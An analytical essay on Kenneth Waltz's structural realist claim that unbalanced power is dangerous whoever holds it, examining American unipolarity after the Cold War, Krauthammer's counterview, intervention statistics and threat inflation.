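# Is Unbalanced Power Dangerous Whoever Holds It? The Structural Realist Argument

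## Waltz's theory and the world it was applied to

Structural realism, or neorealism, is a theory of international politics that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) set out in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. It explains recurring patterns among states, such as rivalry, alliance and war, by two features of the international system: no authority stands above states, and some states have far more power than others. It gives little weight to the character of governments or the aims of leaders. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz used the theory to warn about the United States, which had come out of the Cold War with no rival able to hold it in check. He called such power unbalanced and argued that it can endanger other states even when its holder means well. The argument now has a new use, because a lead in artificial intelligence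 could give one state a larger advantage than the United States ever had.

### Anarchy, self-help and polarity

In Waltz's theory, anarchy means only that no authority above states can enforce rules or protect them. It does not mean disorder, as it does in ordinary speech, and an anarchic system may be calm for decades. Nicaragua's dispute with the United States in the 1980s is a clear example of anarchy in Waltz's sense. Nicaragua went to the International Court of Justice over, among other things, the mining of its waters. The United States, as Waltz recalls, denied the court's jurisdiction, which it had previously accepted. The judges still ruled for Nicaragua in 1986. The United States ignored the ruling, and no higher authority could enforce it, as a state can enforce a judgment against a private citizen.

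Anarchy leads to self-help, the condition in which each state must provide for its own security. Even a state with a strong protector has reason to keep the means to defend itself. Japan had been under American protection since the early 1950s, yet a secret Foreign Ministry report of 1969, which Waltz quotes, set out a policy of forgoing nuclear weapons "for the time being" while keeping the economic and technical means to build them. Western European governments had begun to wonder in the 1950s whether an American president would risk American cities to save theirs. These doubts could arise without any bad behavior in Washington, because a protector decides whether to keep its promise when the time comes, and no court can force it to.

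All international systems are anarchic, so anarchy alone cannot explain why one period differs from another. Waltz explains those differences by the distribution of power. He ranks states by their combined capabilities: population and territory, resources, economy, armed strength, and political stability and competence. The Nixon administration showed what a high rank allows in 1971, when it broke with the Bretton Woods monetary system because the system no longer served American interests. The United States had done most to create that system, and the other members had to adjust. A small member with the same complaint could only have put up with the rules or left.

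The great powers are the states at the top of the ranking, strong enough to shape the whole system, and polarity is the number of them. A multipolar system has three or more, a bipolar system two, and a unipolar system one. The number changes how states behave. In multipolar Europe before 1914, the members of each alliance were of similar strength, so losing one would have left the rest vulnerable, and they stuck together. In the bipolar Cold War, France left NATO's command structure and China broke with the Soviet Union, but neither departure upset the balance of power. Waltz notes that American officials did not treat China's defection as a reason to cut the defence budget at all.

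### How balances form although nobody aims at one

Writers on the balance of power had often treated it as a policy that wise statesmen chose and worked to maintain. The 1979 book derives the same result from much weaker assumptions. Waltz assumes that states are unitary actors (which he admits is a simplification), that they want at least to survive and at most to dominate everyone else, and that they use the means they have more or less sensibly. He adds one condition, that two or more such states coexist with no authority above them.

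When one state pulls ahead, the others have no one to appeal to if it turns on them, so they rely on their own means. They can use internal balancing, which is building up their own economies, armies and strategies, or external balancing, which is forming and enlarging alliances or weakening the opposing one. The terms are still current, and Defense Priorities defines them the same way in *Grand strategy*. The Cold War arms race was mostly internal balancing, since neither superpower could find an ally big enough to matter. The coalitions against Napoleon were external balancing.

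States can choose to do neither, and some do, but Waltz argues that they tend to be invaded, lose their autonomy or be dismembered. The surviving states learn from this. They also copy what has worked for others, as European armies copied the Prussian general staff after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870–71. Over time this pressure pushes power back towards a balance, even if every state is hoping for superiority. Waltz took this reasoning from microeconomics, where every firm would like high prices but competition between firms drives prices down.

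The obvious alternative to balancing is bandwagoning, or siding with the stronger state. Politicians often do this once a party leadership contest has a likely winner. Waltz argued in 1979 that a politician who loses such a contest can still live safely under the winner, whereas a state that helps the strongest side to win may find itself at that side's mercy. He concluded that states tend to join the weaker side when they are free to choose. In 2000 he granted that many states are not free to choose, because they have too few resources to balance and too little room for manoeuvre, and that they jump on the wagon "only later to wish they could fall off".

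Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation before Waltz, explained the struggle for power partly by a drive to dominate that he found in human nature. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz observed that Morgenthau himself had seen that he could explain the struggle without this drive. Where people compete for scarce goods and nobody can arbitrate, a struggle for power follows "simply because men want things". On Waltz's account, better rulers would not end the struggle, because they would inherit the same situation. He could therefore later apply the theory to a liberal democracy without first accusing it of wrongdoing.

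The theory identifies pressures on states and the patterns those pressures tend to produce. "Structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states," as Waltz put it. The 1979 book compares this limit to that of the theory of gravitation, which explains a great deal but cannot trace the path of a falling leaf. Predicting what a particular government will do next requires a theory of how governments respond to pressure, which Waltz did not offer. For example, he had expected NATO to dwindle once the Soviet threat was gone, and when it grew instead, he attributed his mistake to American choices that structure had left open.

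Waltz claimed less about balancing than critics sometimes notice. He expected a strong tendency among major states to balance when they have to, and he expected disrupted balances to return, though the theory cannot predict when. He did not hold that states always balance, or even usually. Showing that bandwagoning is more common would not refute this, he argued, because it would mean drawing a qualitative conclusion from a count, which he called "the numerical fallacy".

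That is a fair reading of his theory, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. If someone points to a dominant state that nobody has balanced, a defender can reply that the balancing has not happened yet. Waltz based his case on a pattern that recurred over centuries, in which other states combined against the Habsburg emperor Charles V, then against Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. These are impressive examples, but by Waltz's own description the strong state in each was trying to dominate, so they leave open whether states also combine against a strong state that is not.

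### The American lead in the 1990s

The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, and within weeks most of the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen. Germany reunited in October 1990, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The international system became unipolar without a war between the two great powers.

The military figures are the most lopsided. The United States spent $283.1 billion on defence in 1999, or 35 percent of the world total, according to a table from Brookings, the Washington research institute. The other NATO members spent another 23 percent, so a single American-led alliance accounted for well over half of the world's military spending. In *America Unrivaled*, a collection of essays on why no counterweight had appeared, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2002) put the American share of military research and development at roughly 80 percent. Brooks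 and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, estimated that the United States would outspend the next fifteen to twenty countries combined in 2003.

The American military lead grew in the 1990s without an American build-up. The United States spent 5.4 percent of its national product on defence in 1990, and Brookings put the figure at about 3 percent a decade later, but other countries cut faster. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the growing lead to the rest of the world spending a smaller share of its income on arms. This fits poorly with the theory, since internal balancing would have meant other states spending a larger share.

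The United States also led economically, but its lead was less extraordinary. By Ikenberry's figures, the American economy grew by 27 percent between 1990 and 1998, the European Union's by 15 percent and Japan's by 9 percent, while Russia's declined steeply. International Monetary Fund data in The National Interest's *Empire Falls* show the American share of world output rising over the decade; in 2006 it was 28 percent, compared with 6 percent for China. But at the start of the 1990s, the American share was about what it had been for most of the century. The period was unusual because the other rich economies, chiefly Japan and Germany, belonged to American allies that showed little wish to turn their wealth into military power.

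Hubert Védrine, the French foreign minister, said in 1999 that American power and influence had no parallel in modern history. The historian Paul Kennedy, who had written a famous book in 1987 on how great powers overreach and decline, went further in February 2002. *Preserving American Primacy* quotes him: "Nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power."

Nuclear weapons remained a major check on American power. Russia's arsenal could destroy the United States, and even China's small force had some deterrent effect. Waltz credited China with five to seven missiles able to reach almost any American target and asked whether Washington would risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego to a few it had failed to find. In the 1990s, unbalanced power therefore let the United States act across most of the world with little fear of organised resistance, but did not enable it to conquer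 or disarm another nuclear power.

### Krauthammer's welcome and Waltz's warning

*The Unipolar Moment* (Krauthammer 1990) gave the period its lasting name. The newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer adapted it from a lecture he had given in Washington that September, a few weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. He thought the Gulf crisis had already disproved most commentators' expectation that several new centres of power would replace the two old ones. In his view, Germany and Japan had stayed out of sight despite their wealth, and only the United States could be a decisive player in any conflict it chose to enter, anywhere. He called the coalition assembling in the Gulf under United Nations resolutions "pseudo-multilateralism", meaning that one dominant power was acting essentially alone and recruiting "a ship here, a brigade there" for appearances.

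Krauthammer welcomed American dominance because he expected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles to carry them, to spread to small, aggressive regimes. He called these regimes "Weapon States" and took Iraq as the model. He thought somebody had to deny them the technology, disarm those that got it anyway and build defences against whatever slipped through, and he saw no candidate but the United States. "The alternative to unipolarity is chaos," he wrote, and he wanted Americans to lead by "unashamedly laying down the rules of world order" and enforcing them. His support for American dominance depended on his forecast that these weapons would spread. In a concession that the essay's admirers seldom repeat, he allowed that if the collapse of communism had been the only change, his vision of a unipolar world might have seemed "at once unnecessary and dangerous".

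Krauthammer and Waltz both saw a single great power, dismissed the idea that international institutions were running things, and thought the situation would pass. Krauthammer expected it to last a generation or so, while Waltz considered unipolarity the least durable arrangement of all. They disagreed about the leader. Krauthammer worried about what would happen if the United States declined to make the rules, while Waltz worried about a rule-maker with nobody to restrain it. The dispute centers on Waltz's claim that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." He went on to write that a dominant state may sincerely believe it acts for peace, justice and the well-being of the world, but it defines those words to its own liking, and others may want something else.

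Waltz's more careful claim is that unbalanced power is a "potential" danger. Earlier in the same article he writes that "unbalanced power is a danger no matter who wields it", though he offers this as something one may believe along with Immanuel Kant. Taken literally, a preponderant state that threatened nobody would count against the earlier version. It would not count against the careful one, because a state can be potentially dangerous, and others can reasonably be wary of it, even if it never does harm. But almost anything powerful is potentially dangerous, so the careful claim is uninformative without further support. Waltz supports it with three propositions: an unchecked state follows its own impulses, its interests spread, and others cannot be sure how it will behave later. The strength of his warning depends on whether these propositions are true.

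## The argument premise by premise

Waltz never set out the argument in numbered steps. Its parts come from four texts: the 1988 article on the origins of war, *America as a Model for the World?* (Waltz 1991), *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) and the 2000 article that contains the warning. The table puts these parts in order and labels each by the kind of evidence that could overturn it. A structural premise rests on anarchy and the distribution of power, a psychological one on how people with power think, and a historical one on what dominant states have done so far.

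| | Step | Kind of claim | Who is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A state that faces no serious threat makes policy from its internal impulses. | Structural | Other states, mostly weak ones |
| 2 | A dominant state takes on more and more tasks and interests abroad. | Historical | The dominant state, through exhaustion, and the states whose affairs it enters |
| 3 | It defines peace and justice to its own liking. | Psychological, in part structural | States that want something else |
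| 4 | Others cannot rely on its future restraint, even if it is restrained now. | Structural | All other states |
| 5 | So unbalanced power is a potential danger to others and, in time, to its holder. | Conclusion | Both |

The argument fails without the step about peace and justice, which is easy to overlook. If everyone wanted what a state wanted, that state could act on impulse all over the world without harming anyone.

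### Impulses, tasks and definitions

Waltz wrote in 2000 that "in the absence of counterweights, a country's internal impulses prevail," and he thought this held for liberal impulses as much as for any others. His example was Bosnia, where he believed an approaching presidential election influenced Washington more than any danger to the United States did. The premise is structural because it concerns the removal of outside pressure, and Waltz left open what the internal impulses would be.

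To add "whoever wields it", Waltz also needed the premise that a state's position shapes its conduct more than its ideology does. He had argued for this in 1991 by comparing the two superpowers. In the early 1960s the United States carried out the largest peacetime military build-up the world had seen, although it was already well ahead in strategic weapons and Khrushchev was trying to cut Soviet forces. The Soviet Union soon followed. For most of the Cold War, each side matched the other's additions, usually with the United States in the lead.

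This comparison supports less than Waltz wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union behaved alike despite their opposed ideologies, but each faced a rival of its own size, so the comparison is evidence about how evenly matched rivals behave. After the Soviet collapse there was only one great power, with no second state in the same position to compare it with. The nearest substitutes are the dominant states of the past.

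Waltz thought that such states take on too many tasks beyond their borders and weaken themselves in the long run. He named republican Rome, tsarist Russia and liberal Britain as cases where expansion was hard to stop once it had momentum. He also cited the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, who had examined 336 polities and agreed with an earlier writer that imperial decay is "primarily a result of the misuse of power". Few of those 336 can have been dominant powers, so the large sample supports Waltz's claim less than it appears to. Waltz had also written in 1993 that during the Cold War the United States identified itself with a wider range of interests than the Soviet Union did, so a state's interests can apparently spread while it still has a rival.

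The premise also complicates the rest of the argument, because if dominant states exhaust themselves, the danger they pose to others ends. Waltz gave exhaustion as one of his two reasons for expecting unipolarity to be brief.

The premise about definitions is psychological to the extent that leaders sincerely mistake their own preferences for the general good, and structural to the extent that nobody can correct them. Waltz quotes a senior official who described the Reagan administration's debate over whether it could dictate another country's form of government. The administration decided it could, because "some rights are more fundamental than the right of nations to nonintervention". The official limited such intervention to undemocratic governments, but Washington would decide which governments those were.

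In *Globalization and American Power*, an essay for The National Interest, Waltz called benign hegemony "something of a contradiction in terms". He quoted a British diplomat who had read about the world's desire for American leadership only in the United States. "Contradiction" is too strong, since a hegemon could do what others want, by luck or by listening to them. According to Ikenberry, the historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks the United States did listen, and that habits of democracy and reciprocity made its relations with Europe and Asia more benign and legitimate than those of the Soviet empire. Gaddis and Waltz can both be right, because the United States could consult its rich allies and still dictate to small states in Central America. In that case, the danger is greatest for states that disagree with the dominant power and have no way to make it listen.

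### Restraint that nobody can guarantee

Waltz's other reason for expecting unipolarity to be brief was that weaker states will worry about the future "even if a dominant power behaves with moderation, restraint, and forbearance". The claim that unbalanced power is dangerous "whoever wields it" depends most on this step, because the step applies even to a state that is behaving well.

The idea is much older than structural realism. François Fénelon (1651–1715), a French archbishop, tutored a possible successor of Louis XIV and later lost the king's confidence. His essay on the balance of power appeared in English in 1720 and was republished on a blog as *Against Universal Monarchy* (2013). He allowed that superior power might be harmless for a time in the hands of an excellent prince, but wrote that the wonder "would cease with his reign". Fénelon blamed the ambition of princes, the flattery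 of courtiers and the prejudices of nations. Waltz argues that anarchy is enough without these causes, because under it no state can be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy, and no government can bind its successors. A good constitution does not remove this uncertainty, as the short life of Germany's Weimar Republic showed.

Good conduct by the dominant state today is less reassuring than one might expect, because its later governments may not be restrained. Suppose that each new government has a 90 percent chance of being restrained, independently of the others. The chance that five in a row are all restrained is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one is not is about 41 percent. Over ten governments, that risk rises to about 65 percent. If each government has a 95 percent chance of being restrained, the risk is about 23 percent over five governments and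 40 percent over ten. In general, if each of *n* governments is restrained with probability *p*, the risk is 1 − *p*ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows, for any *p* below 1.

These probabilities are invented, and independence is a doubtful assumption. If the same institutions and habits restrain either every government or none, the risk stays at 10 percent regardless of the number of governments. If unrestrained governments never come to power twice in the period, the risk could be as high as 50 percent over five governments. A stable democracy is presumably nearer the low end than a personal dictatorship. The risk also depends on how long the dominance lasts. If the state exhausts itself within two governments, each with an independent 90 percent chance of restraint, the risk is only 19 percent, so Waltz's two reasons for thinking unipolarity short-lived are in tension here.

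The same arithmetic applies to Belgium, whose future governments are also uncertain. But Belgium's neighbours could stop an aggressive Belgian government, whereas nobody could stop the dominant state. Unbalanced power therefore increases the damage a bad government could do. The arithmetic is irrelevant to whether unbalanced power also makes bad government more likely.

Kant and Fénelon differed on how far such fears justify action. Kant wrote, in a passage that Waltz quotes, that a weaker country may suffer injury from the mere "condition of a more powerful neighbor prior to any action at all", and that in the state of nature an attack on that neighbour would be warrantable. Taken literally, this would permit preventive war against a state that had done nothing, begun for fear that the balance of power will be worse later. Fénelon was stricter. He required that the danger be "real and pressing",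 that the alliance be defensive, and that it not destroy the power it had formed to limit.

Waltz thought that fear of the future had caused the First World War, which he called a preventive war "all around", though he did not recommend such wars. In 1914 Germany feared Russia's growth, while France and Britain feared Germany's. This is good evidence that governments act on worries about later years. But those governments feared that a rival would become stronger, whereas Waltz's premise concerns a state that is already dominant and may become less kind. The case is therefore little evidence of how strongly governments react to that possibility.

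### Too much power as a risk to its holder

In the 1988 article, Waltz described power as a means and wrote that states run risks "if they have either too little or too much of it". A very weak state may invite an attack that greater strength would have deterred, while a very strong one may prompt others to balance against it. He thought that states ultimately care about security, so sensible statesmen try to have an appropriate amount of power. His warning to the United States was therefore partly advice about its own interest. His second reason for the warning was overstretch. Americans were less than 5 percent of the world's population, and he did not think they could carry their burdens abroad indefinitely.

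In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi 2011), the political scientist Davide Fiammenghi built on Waltz's 1988 remark. He defined security as a state's probability of survival and traced how it changes as the state's relative power rises from almost nothing. At first security rises, because the state can recruit allies and deter rivals. Past a certain threshold it falls, because allies defect and opponents mobilise. Waltz's remark covers this rise and fall. Fiammenghi added that a state can become so strong that no coalition could defeat it, and that other states then have to bandwagon, which makes it secure again.

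If Fiammenghi is right, a state at the very top has little to fear from the others, even though it threatens them most at that point. Waltz could still warn such a state against exhausting itself, but no longer against provoking a coalition. However, Fiammenghi drew an idealised curve and assumed that internal balancing is relatively ineffective. Nuclear weapons make that assumption doubtful, since even an arsenal as small as China's in the 1990s has some deterrent effect without any coalition.

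### Checks and balances at home and abroad

Waltz recalls that the American founders "warned against the perils of power in the absence of checks and balances". He then asks whether unbalanced power is less dangerous in international politics than in national politics, and he clearly expects the answer to be no.

The comparison is sound in one respect. People who design constitutions try not to depend on the virtue of whoever holds office, and a weak state has the same reason not to depend on the virtue of a strong one. Fénelon thought the weak state was worse off than a private person. He argued that a private person has no right to stop a neighbour from growing rich, because laws and magistrates suppress violence between families of unequal power. States have no such protection from the strongest state, so they must restrain it themselves.

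But constitutional checks divide power within a government. They do not give citizens an army to match the state's, and peace inside most countries depends on the state having far more force than its citizens and on rules for using it. A defender of American dominance can reply to Waltz that Congress, the courts and elections restrain the United States whether or not a foreign rival does. This is a serious reply, but those institutions answer to Americans. Chileans, for example, could not vote in American elections when Washington set out to undermine the government of their elected president, Salvador Allende.

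The founders proposed a common government, not a balance of power, as the cure for danger between states. In the sixth *Federalist* paper, which Waltz cites, Alexander Hamilton doubted that the thirteen American states could live in peace as separate republics, since history had seen "almost as many popular as royal wars". He wanted a common government over the thirteen to end the anarchy among them.

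Balancing can also do more harm than domestic checks. A veto or a court ruling delays a policy, whereas states balance through arms and alliances and, if those fail, through war. The analogy is a good reason to distrust unchecked power, but a much weaker reason to think that rival great powers are the right check.

### A structural theory that relies on domestic causes

The main logical objection is that Waltz appeals to causes his theory had excluded. In 1988 he wrote that a theory of the international system has to take "states as states" and ignore the differences among them. Prichard (2024) recalls that Waltz dismissed explanations of war based on the character of states as "reductionist". Yet when Waltz describes the United States after the Cold War, he writes about elections, lobbies and national ambition, and attributes NATO's enlargement partly to the votes of East European communities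 in American cities. If internal impulses determine what an unchecked state does, the danger seems to depend on which state it is.

Waltz's answer is that structures only "shape and shove", a limit he had always put on the theory. He had also written in 1988 that causes inside states interact with structural ones. For a dominant state, this means that the distribution of power affects how much its domestic politics matter, and domestic politics affect what it does with its freedom. Stephen Walt, a former student of Waltz's, made this point about the United States in his introduction to *Article Review Forum 59* (Walt, Craig and colleagues 2016). With no major power to check the country, he argued, ideological fixations and interest groups gained more influence over its foreign policy than they had during the Cold War. A state that powerful and secure "does not have to be very smart", though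 Walt thought its mistakes would still harm it.

This answer removes the contradiction, and it can be tested. When a state loses its only serious rival, its policy should become more erratic and more open to domestic pressure. An essay from the Hoover Institution gives a reason to doubt that this happened. It describes a fairly consistent American approach under presidents of both parties since 1945, with military supremacy as a constant aim. Waltz could accept that the aim was old but argue that the United States went further in pursuing it after the Soviet Union collapsed. If American conduct also stayed the same, the Soviet Union had restrained the United States less than he believed.

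The answer also weakens the conclusion. Other states are exposed to the dominant state's domestic politics, but they are harmed only if those politics turn out badly. Waltz's own historical examples show how much can depend on choice. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, the Prussian chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, persuaded the king not to march on Vienna. Prussia took no Austrian territory, and by 1879 Austria-Hungary was available as an ally. In 1871, with Bismarck still in office, Germany took Alsace and most of Lorraine after defeating France, and earned lasting French enmity.

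Waltz sometimes went beyond the modest claim that dominance frees a state to follow its impulses. In an interview that The National Interest quoted in 2011, he said that the United States singled out weak countries such as Grenada and Panama and beat them up, and he called this "expected behavior" for any dominant power. But if dominance only frees states to follow their impulses, some dominant states should turn out to be gentle. To expect all of them to bully, Waltz would need a reason why their impulses are alike, and the structure of the system does not provide one.

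In *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer 2009), John Mearsheimer, another structural realist, concludes that the strength of Waltz's theory is in explaining how the world should work rather than how it has worked so far. The warning about unbalanced power fits this description rather well, because Waltz was urging prudence on a state that nobody can check, and such a state has lost the outside pressure that might have made it prudent. The only part of the argument that holds for every possible holder of unbalanced power is that others cannot count on the holder to take that advice indefinitely.

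### Dangerous, balanced, or worse than the alternatives

Three claims can each be true without the others: that unbalanced power is dangerous, that other states will balance it, and that it is worse than the alternatives. Readers often take Waltz's warning to contain all three. He encouraged this reading when, soon after calling such power a potential danger, he wrote that it "repels and leads others to try to balance against it".

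A state may be dangerous and still meet no counterweight, because the others are too weak or too divided. Waltz said this had long been true of the Western Hemisphere, where the United States had given its neighbours "ample provocation". Christopher Layne, a realist who had shared Waltz's expectation of a new balance, also separated the question of whether a power is dangerous from whether others balance it. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), he conceded that no new great power had yet emerged to balance the United States, but still thought the case for treating American hegemony as an exception was weak. Conversely, states may arm against a power that would never have hurt them. The lack of a counterweight is some evidence that other governments are not very afraid, but poor evidence that they have nothing to fear, since they may lack the means to create one.

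The claim that unbalanced power is worse than the alternatives needs a comparison, and the argument in the table does not contain one. Fénelon made such a comparison, arguing that a ruler could reach universal dominion only through injustice and long wars, and that the fall of such an empire did further harm. He held that Alexander's generals caused more havoc in dividing his conquests than he had in making them. The American Interest's *The Emerging Overbalance of Power* (2014) instead offers NATO as an example of unbalanced power that benefited the world. NATO is an imperfect example because members of an alliance have a say that outsiders lack, but it was also the main instrument of American leadership in Europe.

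The word "stability" adds to the confusion because it can mean either that a system lasts or that it is peaceful. *Unrest Assured*, an article on unipolarity, avoids the word for this reason. Waltz admitted in 1993 that he had once confused the two meanings. He wrote that multipolarity had lasted about three centuries but was prone to war, while bipolarity was peaceful but did not last as long. His prediction that unipolarity would be brief therefore implies nothing about whether it was more violent than the systems before or after it.

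Waltz's own ranking makes the comparison harder still. In 1988 he preferred two great powers to several, because several are more likely to enter a major war by miscalculation, whereas two tend to overreact, which at worst wastes money and causes limited wars. By 2000 he was predicting that American dominance would give way to several great powers, the arrangement he had ranked lower. This did not worry him because he expected nuclear weapons to keep the peace among the states they protected. Someone who does not share that confidence could accept every step in the table and still prefer American dominance to the world Waltz expected to replace it.

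## How the absence of threats frees policy and widens interests

Waltz claims that an unchecked state follows its own impulses, and the process he describes begins when a serious threat disappears. Mistakes abroad then do the state less harm, because no enemy is strong enough to exploit them. Policy that used to depend on the threat now depends on elections, lobbies and ambition. The state takes on commitments it would once have thought too risky or too remote, and each one gives it a new frontier to protect.

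Waltz wrote in 2000 that "absence of threat permits policy to become capricious". During the Cold War, allies could rely on American protection because protecting them seemed to serve American security. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, Colin Powell, the most senior American general, said he was "running out of demons" and was down to Castro and Kim Il Sung. The United States now had what Defense Priorities (2025) calls a surplus of power, far more than its security required.

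### Bosnia and Central America

War reached Bosnia in 1992, and for three years the United States did little to stop it. Waltz thought Washington acted only after Senator Robert Dole moved to make Bosnia an issue in the coming presidential election, and did so to keep its leading position in Europe. In his view, nothing that happened in Bosnia could endanger Americans, so their government could ignore the war until it became a domestic political issue.

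The timing fits another explanation equally well. Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, the Senate passed Dole's bill to lift the arms embargo on Bosnia later that month, and NATO's sustained bombing began at the end of August. The president would have acted at about the same time whether he was moved by the massacre or worried about Dole. The case does support the claim that no security interest forced Washington either to stay out or to go in. It also suggests that an unchecked state can endanger others by neglect.

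Waltz's second example was Central America, where he found "little evidence of self-restraint in the absence of countervailing power" over the past century. He also cited the nearby Dominican Republic, where 23,000 American troops arrived within a week in 1965 because Washington thought the elected president, Juan Bosch, too weak to bring order. (Waltz has the troops toppling Bosch. In fact Dominican officers had deposed him in 1963, and the troops kept his supporters from restoring him.)

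These cases differ from Bosnia because Washington felt threatened for much of that century, above all by communism, even though it had no neighbour that could resist it. Waltz treats the absence of a threat and the absence of a counterweight as one condition, but a threat affects what a government wants to do, while a counterweight affects what it can get away with. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the Cato Institute on American threat perception, argues that the Soviet Union kept American forces out of Eastern Europe and discouraged escalation in Korea and Vietnam, but did little to prevent interventions in most of the Third World. Fear of communism even led some governments to invite American forces in. A rival can therefore give a government a reason to intervene in one place while preventing it from intervening in another.

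### How one commitment leads to another

NATO is Waltz's best example of how interests spread. When the alliance takes in a new member, it promises to defend that country and also becomes concerned about disorder just across the new border. The Balkan wars became NATO's concern as well as Europe's, and Americans believed they had to lead because the alliance's credibility was at stake. Waltz saw no logical stopping point for enlargement west of Russia.

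He mentioned the Roman, Russian and British empires only in passing, but the Russian case shows the process clearly. In 1864 the foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, explained to other governments why Russia was advancing into Central Asia. He argued that a state that wants a quiet border subdues the raiders beyond it, and then has to defend its new subjects against raiders farther out. He admitted that it was hard to know where to stop. Britain similarly occupied Egypt in 1882, largely to protect the route to India, and then began to worry about the upper Nile.

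However, Russia and Britain both had powerful rivals, and in Central Asia each advanced partly to forestall the other. Their expansion therefore shows that commitments multiply, but not that unbalanced power is the cause. Rome fits the argument better, since it kept expanding after defeating Carthage, its strongest rival.

Stephen Walt describes a more recent chain of events in The Harvard Gazette's *Memo to America* (2018). In the 1990s the United States decided to contain Iran and Iraq at the same time, which required it to keep troops in Saudi Arabia. Their presence was one reason Osama bin Laden decided to attack the United States, and Walt thinks the attacks of September 2001 might not have happened without it. Bin Laden had other grievances, so this is a guess. But if Walt is right, a commitment that seemed to require little in 1993 led to the longest war in American history.

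### Counting American interventions

Sidita Kushi and Monica Toft tried to measure how often the United States uses its freedom to intervene. Their Military Intervention Project, based at Tufts University, covers 1776 to 2019 and counts threats, displays of force and confirmed covert operations as well as actual uses of force and wars. Sending an aircraft carrier to another country's coast can therefore qualify. Tufts Now (2023) reports 393 interventions, 114 of them after 1989. The three decades after the Cold War account for 29 percent of the interventions but only 12 percent of the years.

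An older project counts interventions by all states, which allows a comparison with the rest of the world. Kisangani and Pickering's *International Military Intervention, 1989-2005* extends two other researchers' count for 1946 to 1988. The project's definition of intervention is narrower because it requires regular troops to cross a border.

| Who intervened | Period | Interventions | Per year |
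|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1950–1989 | about 82 | 2.1 |
| United States | 1990–1999 | 42 | 4.2 |
| United States | 2000–2019 | 72 | 3.6 |
| All states (narrower definition) | 1946–1988 | 667 | 15.5 |
| All states (narrower definition) | 1989–2005 | 447 | 26.3 |

The American rate nearly doubled after the Cold War. Waltz's supporters can read this as a state acting on impulse, and one of the project's findings supports this reading more strongly than the totals do. According to Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022), American hostility was roughly proportional to that of its rivals until the end of the Cold War, after which the United States escalated while its rivals de-escalated. If outside danger had still been driving policy, American hostility should have fallen too.

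Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, used time-series models to test whether the change in polarity still made a difference after accounting for earlier interventions and other likely causes. They found a significant rise in US interventions after 1990 and concluded that unipolarity may push the dominant state into more militarised disputes, though not necessarily increase disputes across the system as a whole. But they had only one state and one transition to study, so anything else that changed around 1990 and is missing from the models could look like an effect of unipolarity.

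The table suggests one such change. The yearly rate of interventions by all states was about 70 percent higher after 1988 than before, even though other powers still checked most of those states. Perhaps there were more occasions to intervene, as states collapsed and Moscow stopped protecting its clients. The comparison is rough, because the Kansas State data include supportive and humanitarian deployments and the total includes American ones. Still, I would not attribute the whole American increase to impulse. *Integrated Realism and Hegemonic Military Intervention in Unipolarity* (2003) notes that the United States stayed out of several post-Soviet and African crises. This selectiveness could reflect prudence, although Waltz would call it capricious.

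Better records could also inflate the recent share. An early version of the dataset, described in the Center for Strategic Studies' *MIP Research*, had more than 500 interventions, over a third of them after 1999. In the later version the share since 2000 is 18 percent, so revision roughly halved it. Secrecy has the opposite effect, and Kushi says the count for the years since 2001 is certainly too low. The project also found that the United States once displayed force more often than it used it and now does the reverse. Record-keeping is a less likely explanation for that change, because a fleet off a foreign coast is easier to document than a night raid.

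The United States intervened abroad at least as frequently in the 1990s as in the following two decades, though the later wars were much larger. The attacks of September 2001 therefore do not easily explain American activism. Quillette's *The Multipolarity Mirage* (2025) argues that the United States let its military strength atrophy in the 1990s and began to limit its engagement abroad, until al-Qaeda prompted it to act again. The defence budget did shrink as a share of national product, but the frequency of interventions is evidence against the claim about engagement.

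### Why a safe state exaggerates threats

American leaders went on describing a dangerous world, which is odd if the United States had become safer. Friedman calls this threat inflation, meaning speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. A speaker can do this without lying, for example by warning a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches and citing deaths in the Canadian Rockies.

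Friedman observes that American foreign policy rarely endangers Americans at home. For the Athenians of Thucydides, a bad decision could end in conquest and mass death. For most Americans, he argues, even the failed war in Iraq meant little more than slightly higher taxes or debt. A safe state can therefore pursue goals that have little to do with safety, such as status or the spread of its values. Leaders still present these optional policies as necessary for security, because appeals to danger persuade voters better than anything else. A president also needs to persuade many people, since the American system divides power among many offices and committees.

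The policies then persist because their costs are spread across so many people. Suppose a military programme costs $33 billion a year. That is about $100 for each American, too little for most people to study the programme, let alone organise against it. The money matters a great deal to the service that runs the programme, the companies that build it and the towns where they build it. These groups also have most of the information, much of it secret. When an enemy disappears, they look for another that suits the weapons and skills they already have, so alarm can grow as danger recedes. New politicians hear little besides these groups' warnings and learn to repeat them.

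The fall in defence spending after 1990 seems to count against this theory. Friedman can reply that he predicts that threats will be exaggerated but thinks the exaggeration usually fails. He also expects presidents who want to cut the military budget to play threats down. These replies are reasonable, but the theory still explains why alarm is common better than it predicts how the government will respond.

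Unlike Waltz, Friedman does not think that every state with American power would act as the United States does. Germany and Japan learned from defeat to distrust military force, and they have laws and traditions that limit the influence of their armed forces. On this view, power gives a state the opportunity to act as the United States does, and its institutions and history affect whether it does so. This makes the mechanism more believable but weakens the claim that unbalanced power is dangerous "whoever wields it".

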